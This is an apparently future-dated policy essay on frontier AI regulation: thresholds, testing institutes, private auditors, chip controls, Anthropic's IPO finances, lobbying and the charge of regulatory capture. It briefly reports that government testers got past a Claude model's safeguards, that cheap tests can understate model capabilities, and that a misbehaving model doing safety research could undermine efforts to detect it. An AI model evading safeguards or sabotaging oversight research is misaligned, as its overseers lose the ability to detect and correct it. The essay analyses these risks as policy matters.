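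The code's effect on companies is less clear. In August 2026 the AI Office sent formal questions to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks about compliance, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. An open letter that November, summarised in Uuk's (2026) *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Until the EU can check them, the code may mainly produce paperwork.

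### Rules that apply above a threshold

A law can also apply automatically once a model passes a threshold. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶. Developers can estimate the figure before training begins, so legislators don't have to act each time a developer plans a more powerful model.

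The Chinese company DeepSeek provided an early example of how better algorithms can bring a powerful model in below a compute threshold. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter in use and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. DeepSeek's V3 model used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

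DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a third of the computation needed to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. In January 2025, with some further training, DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, which came close to OpenAI's best released model on several mathematics and programming tests. Meanwhile, developers are spending more on computing, so models that are no longer near the frontier also pass the threshold. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025, and each takes up some of a regulator's time.

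The Commission can change the EU's threshold without amending the Act, and can designate a model that falls below it. In California, officials can recommend a new definition, but the legislature has to adopt it. The EU's threshold should therefore stay current longer than California's definition, if the Commission uses its powers.

Capability thresholds depend on what a model can do, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Developers introduced them in their safety frameworks, which now have legal weight in the EU and California. Signatories to the EU's code must give their frameworks to the AI Office, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

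A capability threshold measures danger more directly than a compute threshold, but its reliability depends on the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers' frameworks differ in how they define levels of risk, how often they require tests and how much margin they leave between test results and the threshold. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute warned that cheap tests can understate a model's cyber abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A developer that pays for too small a test could therefore honestly report that its model is below a threshold when the model actually exceeds it.

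### Public testing institutes

Britain and the United States both announced government institutes to test advanced AI in November 2023, without waiting for an AI statute. An institute can start testing a model as soon as the developer provides access, and can finish in weeks. Neither institute can compel a company to provide access or delay a release.

Late in 2024, the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. In most cases, the American testers got past its safeguards with publicly available techniques. Other companies' models had similar weaknesses, and Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet. Both governments learned of the problem early, but the test gave them no power to require a fix.

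Britain's AI Security Institute has since grown, and now reports a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. Its parent department, DSIT, says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list multiple vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from its American counterpart. Developers can fix such vulnerabilities before criminals find them, so the tests can help even without legal powers.

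The American centre has had a harder time. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers could see what the models could do. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, a day after reports that the White House might require approval of new models before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

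But Transformer reports that the White House had removed the centre's new director in April, four days after he started, and that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still had no permanent leader in November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been instructed to report informally to the White House (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Critics fear that this will let politicians influence the centre's findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more attention and money.

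The table compares these institutes and the EU's AI Office with four of the companies that pay for AI's expansion.

| Organisation | Resources in 2026 | Role in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff | Tests models by agreement |
| US CAISSI | $10 million a year, less than a third of the British institute's staff | Tests models by agreement |
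| EU AI Office | 145 staff, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance | Can demand access, restrict models and seek fines |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | About $725 billion in planned capital spending | Build models or supply computing power |

The companies' total spending, which Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results, comes to about $83 million an hour, roughly what the British institute spends in a year. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because the total includes data centres for ordinary cloud services, and testing a model costs far less than building one. It matters more whether an institute can afford enough computing and skilled staff to run good tests.

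The American centre probably cannot. Its funding has stayed at $10 million for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill would double that, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the experts it needs can easily earn more in industry. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times the funding. IFP, a think tank, puts the American centre's operating budget at $15 million, which would explain most of the difference between the two estimates.

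The EU has stronger powers but few people to use them. The unit responsible for frontier models had 36 people just before its powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for the AI Office, but the hires depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

Britain is expanding its institute faster. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises the institute another £120 million, without giving a period. The same package includes up to £200 million in AI credits, about three times the institute's annual budget, from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory. The credits don't go to the institute, but accepting such large gifts may make it harder for ministers to be strict with the two companies.

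### Private auditors and regulatory markets

Governments could also leave much of the checking to private firms that can pay industry salaries. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. Their system would work as follows:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that show they can achieve it.
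3. Every AI developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government checks the regulators' results and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

The private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of overseeing AI, and could change their methods without asking a legislature. The government would need to judge only a few regulators instead of every model. Judging them is easier for frequent harms, such as discrimination in hiring, than for rare disasters. If a badly overseen company had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and its regulator would look competent.

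Developers might also choose the most lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies, which earn fees from the companies whose debt they rate, gave high ratings to many of the mortgage investments that collapsed in 2007 and 2008. Esther Duflo and her colleagues (2013) found a partial remedy in a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. AI audits would be harder to repeat than pollution readings, but a government could still assign the auditors and control their pay.

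New York City has had compulsory AI audits since July 2023, when it began enforcing a law that requires employers to commission an independent bias audit before using certain hiring software, and to publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The others were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software is covered. The law created a market for auditors, but this discretion makes it easy for employers to avoid.

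Rules for frontier models give auditors a weaker role than Hadfield and Clark proposed. California's SB 53 makes large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but does not require an audit. Another California bill, SB 813, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits, but it stalled in 2025. The EU's code calls for outside evaluations of the riskiest models, but allows exceptions, such as when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can limit independent evaluators' access and stop using them. Licensing auditors would not by itself solve this, since they also need a legal right to see the evidence.

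### Slowing development to the speed of oversight

If oversight cannot become fast enough, governments could slow development instead. They could limit the computing power used in a training run, license large data centres, or make developers wait between stages. A developer that produces a new generation of models every six months would produce six in three years, but only four if the law added a three-month wait to each. Testers would have more time with each model, and rivals under the same law would face the same delay.

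Chips are the most practical thing to control because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but smugglers still get some through. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that they had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The uncertainty matters because a few tens of thousands of chips can train a powerful model.

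Governments can also delay a finished model, as the US administration did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June 2026 and later with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A delay is of little use if the people who decide when to end it ignore the tests. Transformer describes the Anthropic decision as the result of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, officials and business leaders. The government's own testers had apparently evaluated a model days earlier, but their findings seem to have made little difference.

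A limit that binds rival countries needs a way to detect cheating. Yonadav Shavit, then a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed one in 2023:

1. Inspectors keep track of advanced chips from the factory onwards.
2. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is working on.
3. Developers keep records of how they trained their models.
4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that the fingerprints match the developers' records.

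Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of chips held evidence of a forbidden training run, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. But the method works only if nobody can tamper with the records and inspectors know where the chips are, since smuggled chips would not be in the sample.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, with support from 20 other countries and the EU. The EU's technology commissioner acknowledged that the US government opposes international regulation. An inspection system without the United States would leave out most leading developers, and if China didn't take part, American companies would have a strong argument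 for refusing inspection.

### The case against haste

Some critics think governments should worry more about regulating badly than about regulating late. Adam Thierer argues that people learn how to use a technology safely through trial and error, and that policies based on worst-case scenarios prevent many of the best outcomes. Marchant, who is more worried about the pacing problem, also thinks lawmakers often pass hard law before people understand or agree on what it should do.

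In 1995, Utah passed a pioneering law on electronic signatures based on one technology, in which licensed companies would vouch for the owners of encryption keys. Businesses largely adopted simpler methods, and the state repealed the law in 2006. An AI law that required a particular safety test could fail in the same way. Companies would keep paying for the test after researchers had found a better one, and customers might trust a model because it had passed.

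Some evidence also supports David Sacks's complaint that the fixed costs of regulation fall hardest on small firms. After the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps on Google's app store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half, according to a 2022 study by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues. Some of the lost apps may have misused people's data, so losing them may have done some good, but the fall in new apps suggests that the rules also discouraged some useful ones. California tried to avoid this problem by applying SB 53's main duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This threshold protects small firms, but it also exempts any small firm that builds a dangerous model.

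Rules that slow AI also postpone its benefits and may help foreign competitors. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* links the worry about competitors to both the EU's postponement and President Trump's order against state AI laws. These arguments are strongest for ordinary uses of AI, where people can see and correct mistakes, and weaker for a model that might cause a catastrophe, because society might not survive to learn from the mistake.

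### Rules that expire or change

Legislators can reduce the risk of a bad early law by making it easy to revise. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Lawmakers then have to review the evidence again, and a useless requirement does not survive just because nobody had time to repeal it. But useful laws can lapse too. A US law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired in September 2025 during a budget dispute, despite support in both parties. Congress later revived it temporarily.

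Sunset clauses also give lobbyists a regular chance to end a law just by persuading legislators to do nothing. If the danger is serious, it may be safer to keep the legal duty and require regular reviews of its details. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals works this way. Its members can tighten the schedule for chemicals it already covers, and the change binds all of them about six months later without new ratification. They did this several times as the science improved and substitutes became available.

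An AI law could likewise make developers test their most capable models before using or releasing them, and let an expert agency update the tests and thresholds. The agency would need good staff, independence from ministers and companies, and limits on what it could change without the legislature. It would also need to relax rules that proved useless, as the NIH did with recombinant DNA. Legislators could then act before they knew all the details, without binding companies to every early mistake.

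## What companies earn from speed and spend on the rules

If an agency can hold back a model until it finishes testing, the developer loses time. Outsiders used to guess what that time was worth, because the leading independent AI developers were private companies. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus for its stock market listing, with detailed accounts of a business that consists almost entirely of building and selling frontier AI.

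### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. It added almost $17 billion in the third quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) attributes about $94 billion of it to an accounting charge that arose because investors' convertible notes became more valuable as the company did. The business roughly broke even, with an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

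Most of Anthropic's computing power goes into developing and using AI internally. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving customers took $2.4 billion of an $8.9 billion computing bill in the first half, while training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers. If it stopped developing new models, it could be very profitable, but probably not for long. Usage-based sales bring in 79% of its revenue, so many customers can cut their spending quickly if a rival releases something better. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports the company's warning that without enough computing power it might be "unable to train models that remain competitive".

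Copying may shorten a model's useful life further. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), these customers probably include other developers who train their own models on Claude's answers.

Anthropic also relies on its models to build their successors. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Those figures exaggerate the gain in research speed, for the reasons METR gave when it discounted similar claims. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as a business plan centered on recursive self-improvement and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve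 it.

The company also warned investors about the danger of this plan. It wrote that using AI in research may make its models advance "more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safeguards, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Its models do a growing share of its safety research, so a misbehaving model could undermine the work meant to detect it (Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Anthropic added in an amended filing that it might soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated progress, and that it had not always noticed such acceleration promptly. The company did not think any current model had crossed the threshold, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

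The 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus show that its managers knew of the danger of a catastrophe and told investors about it while asking for money to continue. They do not show how probable Anthropic considers a catastrophe, because lawyers include unlikely dangers as well as likely ones, partly so that shareholders cannot later sue the company for hiding something. The disclosure is good evidence for half of the first proposition, that developers press on despite known risks, but it does not establish whether they do so for profit.

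### How fixed costs make delay dangerous

By 10 November, Anthropic had agreed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. About half of the total is due before the end of 2030, according to Mint. Anthropic will pay Elon Musk's SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month under several agreements once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

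Anthropic must pay many of these bills whether or not it uses the computers. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the filing, in which the total was smaller, at $518 billion. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it commits to paying before anyone knows how capable its next models will be or how long they will take to test.

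A rough calculation shows why the company needs to keep growing:

- Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest computing deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the capacity.
- Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year.
- If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, it would pass $103 billion a year in about three months.
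- If growth fell to 10% a quarter, it would take about 13 months.

Even then, Anthropic would have to pay its staff and cover its other costs. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) warns that the company could struggle to meet its commitments if demand for its products is nearing saturation. A safety rule could have a similar effect if it delayed Anthropic's models while rivals kept releasing theirs. If the rule delayed every competitor too, customers would have less reason to leave, although some might spend less on AI until better models arrived.

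A short delay is much less threatening. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its listing and a private share sale in November raised about $107 billion, nearly all of it for the company. Together, these are more than three times what it must pay on its commitments in the following year. Anthropic also says that customers want more computing than it can supply, so when it postponed a training run in November, it could have used some of the chips intended for training to serve customers instead of leaving them idle.

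Shareholders may be more impatient than the company's finances require. On its first day of trading Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion, roughly 30 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter pace. That price makes sense only if investors expect enormous growth. But when Amodei announced the training delay on 30 November, the shares rose more than 10% during trading, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The shares were recovering from a fall the week before, and investors had other news to consider, so the rise does not prove that they welcomed the delay, but it does count against the claim that markets punish every sign of caution.

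### Who can overrule Anthropic's managers

Ordinary shareholders cannot force Anthropic to hurry. Its seven co-founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so four of them can decide. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that public shareholders together have the remaining 49.9%.

A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and are supposed to represent its public purpose. The Trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can replace directors until a majority of the board is willing to dismiss him. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust could restrain the founders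 only while many employees agreed with it.

This structure gives managers unusual freedom to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic told investors that its public purpose might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. The same freedom would also protect managers who chose speed. The founders own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the price of the November offering (The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026)). They have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares, but each founder would still keep an average of more than $4 billion in stock.

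Investors also have power that does not depend on votes. Anthropic may need to sell more shares, and Amodei has said that he would like the company to borrow. Buyers and lenders can demand a higher return, or refuse to provide money, if they think the company is falling behind.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI faces similar pressure, though it has published less about its finances. In November 2025 Sam Altman said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. At the time, its revenue was running at around $20 billion a year. A few months later, OpenAI told investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. Some of the $1.4 trillion was evidently flexible, and the commitments AI companies announce may often overstate what they have to pay.

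OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, but Altman later ruled out listing that year. He called it "ill-advised" given concerns about AI safety, according to KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). The delay may have been responsible, prudent in a nervous market, or both.

A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that a safety committee could halt a release. Like Anthropic's Trust, the committee can resist commercial pressure only if its members are willing to use their powers.

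Google can more easily afford to wait. Its parent company, Alphabet, earned about $132 billion in profit in 2025, mostly from advertising, and could pay for idle data centres for years. But Google could lose advertising revenue if people begin to ask a rival's chatbot instead of searching with Google. Alphabet does not publish separate accounts for Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, so outsiders cannot tell how much it expects to earn from faster research. Google also profits from Anthropic's growth, since it sells Anthropic computing power and owns a stake worth more than $100 billion. The two companies therefore compete less fully than the rivals in most mathematical models of a race.

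### Lobbying and campaign money

American companies must disclose what they spend lobbying the federal government. OpenAI's total rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000 and then to about $3 million. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent about $26 million in 2025.

These sums are small for such companies. Anthropic's lobbying in 2025 cost little more than a thousandth of what it spent on computing in the first half of that year. Lobbying costs little compared with a few months' delay, so a company would have reason to try to change a law even if it thought its chances were slim. The disclosures list the subjects that lobbyists discussed but usually not what they asked for, and they leave out most spending on advertising, research and state politics. The campaign group Corporate Europe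 Observatory estimated in 2025 that technology companies spent €151 million a year lobbying the EU, up from €113 million two years earlier. That figure also covers far more than AI.

Much more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI were among its largest backers. The PAC supports a single, light national framework for AI and opposes a patchwork of state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta has funded its own committees to influence state elections.

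Leading the Future follows the example of Fairshake, a committee that cryptocurrency companies financed. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the industry, and he lost. Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points, so Brown might well have lost anyway. But other politicians noticed, and the next year Congress passed a law that the industry wanted. A campaign like this can influence legislation without changing many election results, because legislators who fear becoming the next target may drop a bill before anyone votes on it.

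The November 2026 elections are hard to interpret for the same reason. Democrats won majorities in both houses. The Korea Times attributes part of their success to voters' doubts about data centres, and The Business Times thinks the result and public concern about AI made a safety law more likely. The result was unfavourable for people who had paid to prevent strict regulation. However, Leading the Future supported candidates from both parties, so the change of majority was not necessarily a defeat for it, and a large national swing can hide the effect of campaign spending in individual districts.

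### What companies asked for and what they got

Evidence that a company caused a law to be weak, rather than just wanted it to be, is stronger if the company made a specific request, the text then changed to match it, and the officials responsible gave that request as a reason. California's SB 1047 meets all three conditions at one stage but not at another.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and pay for yearly outside audits. The attorney general could have sued developers whose models caused serious harm. Anthropic had asked for changes during the summer, and legislators dropped a proposed new state agency and reduced the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred.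 The bill's author, Scott Wiener, said the amendments addressed Anthropic's core concerns. Anthropic then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that it could drive engineers out of California and that Congress should deal with the matter. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, so it might miss smaller but equally dangerous ones. The companies had made related arguments, but so had academics and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The industry may have persuaded Newsom, or he may already have agreed with it. A year later he signed the narrower SB 53, which Anthropic supported, so the veto delayed and weakened regulation but did not prevent it.

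The industry's biggest defeat in Congress was over a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1. In March 2025 OpenAI had suggested that the federal government shield AI companies from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with federal officials. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta then supported the ban. Amodei opposed it and asked for a federal transparency law instead. He warned that without a federal plan the country would have "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop", as CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports. An attempt to revive the idea in a defence bill also failed in 2025.

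President Trump's December 2025 order then gave the industry part of what it wanted without a vote. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the president's AI adviser at the time, promoted it. Companies that lose in one branch of government can try another, so a single vote is weak evidence about their influence. But the order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and California's SB 53 took effect as planned.

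OpenAI asked EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high-risk" in themselves, according to a document *Time* magazine obtained in 2023. The final AI Act set separate requirements for such models. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The European Commission at first ruled out any pause, but in November it proposed a delay.

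| Decision | What companies wanted | What happened | Evidence that they caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–2024 | No automatic high-risk label for general-purpose AI | Separate duties for general-purpose models | Moderate: a written request and a similar result, but many other lobbyists |
| SB 1047 amendments, 2024 | A weaker role for the state before harm occurs | Legislators made several of the changes | Strong: the bill's author linked them to Anthropic's concerns |
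| SB 1047 veto, 2024 | No state law of this kind | Veto, then a narrower law in 2025 | Moderate: similar arguments, but independent critics made them too |
| Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | National rules or none | The Senate refused by 99 to 1 | None, because the effort failed |
| Delay to the EU's high-risk duties, 2026 | A two-year pause | A delay of 16 months for most of the uses affected | Moderate: a public request, but the technical standards were also late |

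The table probably understates the companies' influence, because it would not show a private conversation that stopped a bill. Even so, large companies have often wanted different things and often failed to get them. They had the most success asking for narrower or later rules, and found a complete ban on regulation much harder to win.

### Companies that ask for binding rules

In 2025, Amodei wanted little more than transparency. By June 2026, he was asking for mandatory outside tests and a government agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model. He compared this with aviation, where regulators must approve an aircraft before it flies (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). Amodei says he and other safety advocates first asked for light measures because few politicians or companies would consider anything stronger and nobody yet knew what form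 AI's effects would take.

His essay of 30 November sets out five principles for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them:

1. **Risk assessments.** Developers would have to assess a new model's risks when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents to the public.
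2. **Tests and audits.** A government agency, or private bodies that it licenses, would test models and audit developers. The authorities could block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, under a defined procedure.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would work inside each developer, with access close to an employee's.
4. **A speed limit.** A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. A regulator could extend the wait.
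5. **Standards that rise with capability.** The authorities could stop the training or use of a model that reached a certain level of capability without matching safety and security.

Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in many areas. Companies that obeyed the AI rules would still be liable if their negligence caused harm. He also supports three bills to tighten US export controls on AI chips and related technology.

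Altman and Brockman published their memo hours later. They argued for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that pursues the aims its makers intend, if they could not understand it. Such a limit would restrict the technology itself, whereas most of Amodei's principles concern how companies develop and test it. It would also be difficult to enforce unless researchers agreed on how to measure capability relative to people.

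Brockman's political spending makes the memo harder to assess. He could pay for a campaign against state laws and, without contradiction, support a strong national law. But until Congress passes one, defeating state laws leaves developers with fewer rules.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has put more emphasis on international institutions. In 2025 he proposed a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where countries would study the most advanced AI together, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to monitor dangerous projects. His plan addresses rivalry between countries, which Amodei's American law could not remove. But it would need the cooperation that the Baruch Plan failed to secure for nuclear weapons.

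### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, and more than a year later he dismissed Amodei's latest plan in the same terms. His suspicion is consistent with the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would require less extra work from Anthropic than from a rival that had none.

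Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, claims that Anthropic, its founders and investors, and the effective altruism movement control the organisations that would carry out the tests. (Effective altruists try to use evidence to do the most good, and many work on AI safety.) The claim is exaggerated, since Amodei's plan would also let government agencies do the testing. But AI safety is a small field with many shared funders and personal ties, and a regulator should take that seriously. The Gujarat experiment suggests that companies should at least not choose or pay their own evaluators.

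A company that cared only about profit would probably ask for a single weak national standard that overrode state laws, and for protection from lawsuits if it complied. OpenAI's proposal of March 2025 contained much of this. Amodei's principles would leave states free to go further and keep companies liable. His speed limit would also restrict whichever company had just built the best model more than its rivals, because that company would have to wait before using its main advantage. The best reply to Sacks's charge is that Amodei has asked for rules that would put some burden on Anthropic.

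The reply is weaker for small competitors. Amodei's rules would not apply to most start-ups at first, but a start-up that approached the frontier would have to pay for audits and evaluators before it had much revenue. Sacks is right that this could protect the established companies. Public funding for tests and lighter duties for firms whose models were well below the danger level would reduce the problem. Tighter export controls would also help Anthropic against Chinese rivals, though they might cost Nvidia, its investor and supplier, a good deal in sales.

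Anthropic does not seem to have firm control over its regulators either. As Nolan reports, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon has designated the company a national security risk. The company might still gain influence over a future administration.

A law that helps a company can also be good for the public. DuPont supported limits on CFCs when it was well placed to sell the replacements, and the ozone layer benefited. Legislators can therefore decide on Amodei's proposals without settling whether he is sincere, but they need to know whether the tests would catch dangerous models, who would choose the evaluators, and whether a new company could afford to comply.

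### Evidence of motive

A company's spending is often more informative than its stated priorities. Anthropic tells investors that safety work is "resource-intensive" and competes with computing power and staff for limited funds, but it does not give a safety budget, which would be the most useful figure. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research went to safety during a sample week in July. This seems low for a company that warns of existential risk, but safety research may need more people and fewer chips than training does, and one week may not be typical.

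Opposite motives can also lead to the same spending. If Anthropic's founders wanted only to get rich, they would buy enormous amounts of computing power, automate their research, list the company and try to influence the law. They would do the same if they wanted only to prevent a catastrophe and believed that a careful company must stay at the frontier to have any influence. The prospectus therefore shows how strong the incentive is to move quickly, but not whether managers value money for itself, for the research it buys or for the influence it brings.

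An observer could tell these motives apart only in cases where safety and income conflicted and the company had to choose. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company had more than $200 billion available at the time. The promise will be harder to keep if growth slows while the computing bills continue.

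## What AI researchers and employees say

Financial records show how strongly a company's incentives favour speed, but not why researchers who could easily find other work keep working on a technology that may be dangerous. Researchers usually say they are motivated by curiosity, recognition, career rewards, or belief in the technology's benefits. Thousands have answered surveys about the risks, and some have signed public letters or resigned.

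### Why researchers carry on

The American sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists work largely for recognition, which their colleagues give to whoever publishes a discovery first. He pointed to the long history of quarrels over who discovered something first, such as Newton's with Leibniz over calculus. Bystanders with nothing to gain often joined in, so he concluded that scientists were defending a rule of their profession as well as their vanity.

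The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein later measured how much scientists lose by finishing second. They studied biologists who work out the shapes of proteins, because a public database shows when two teams were working on the same protein. The team that came second was 18% less likely to publish in a leading journal and received 20% fewer citations, a smaller penalty than the biologists expected. In a related study, Hill and Stein found that teams rushed the most promising proteins and did poorer work on them. If AI researchers behave the same way, they will hurry most on the most important advances, even where nobody stands to profit.

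Pay adds to the pressure to move quickly. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Employees who own shares in Anthropic or OpenAI also become richer when their company grows, which gives them a personal stake in how fast it moves.

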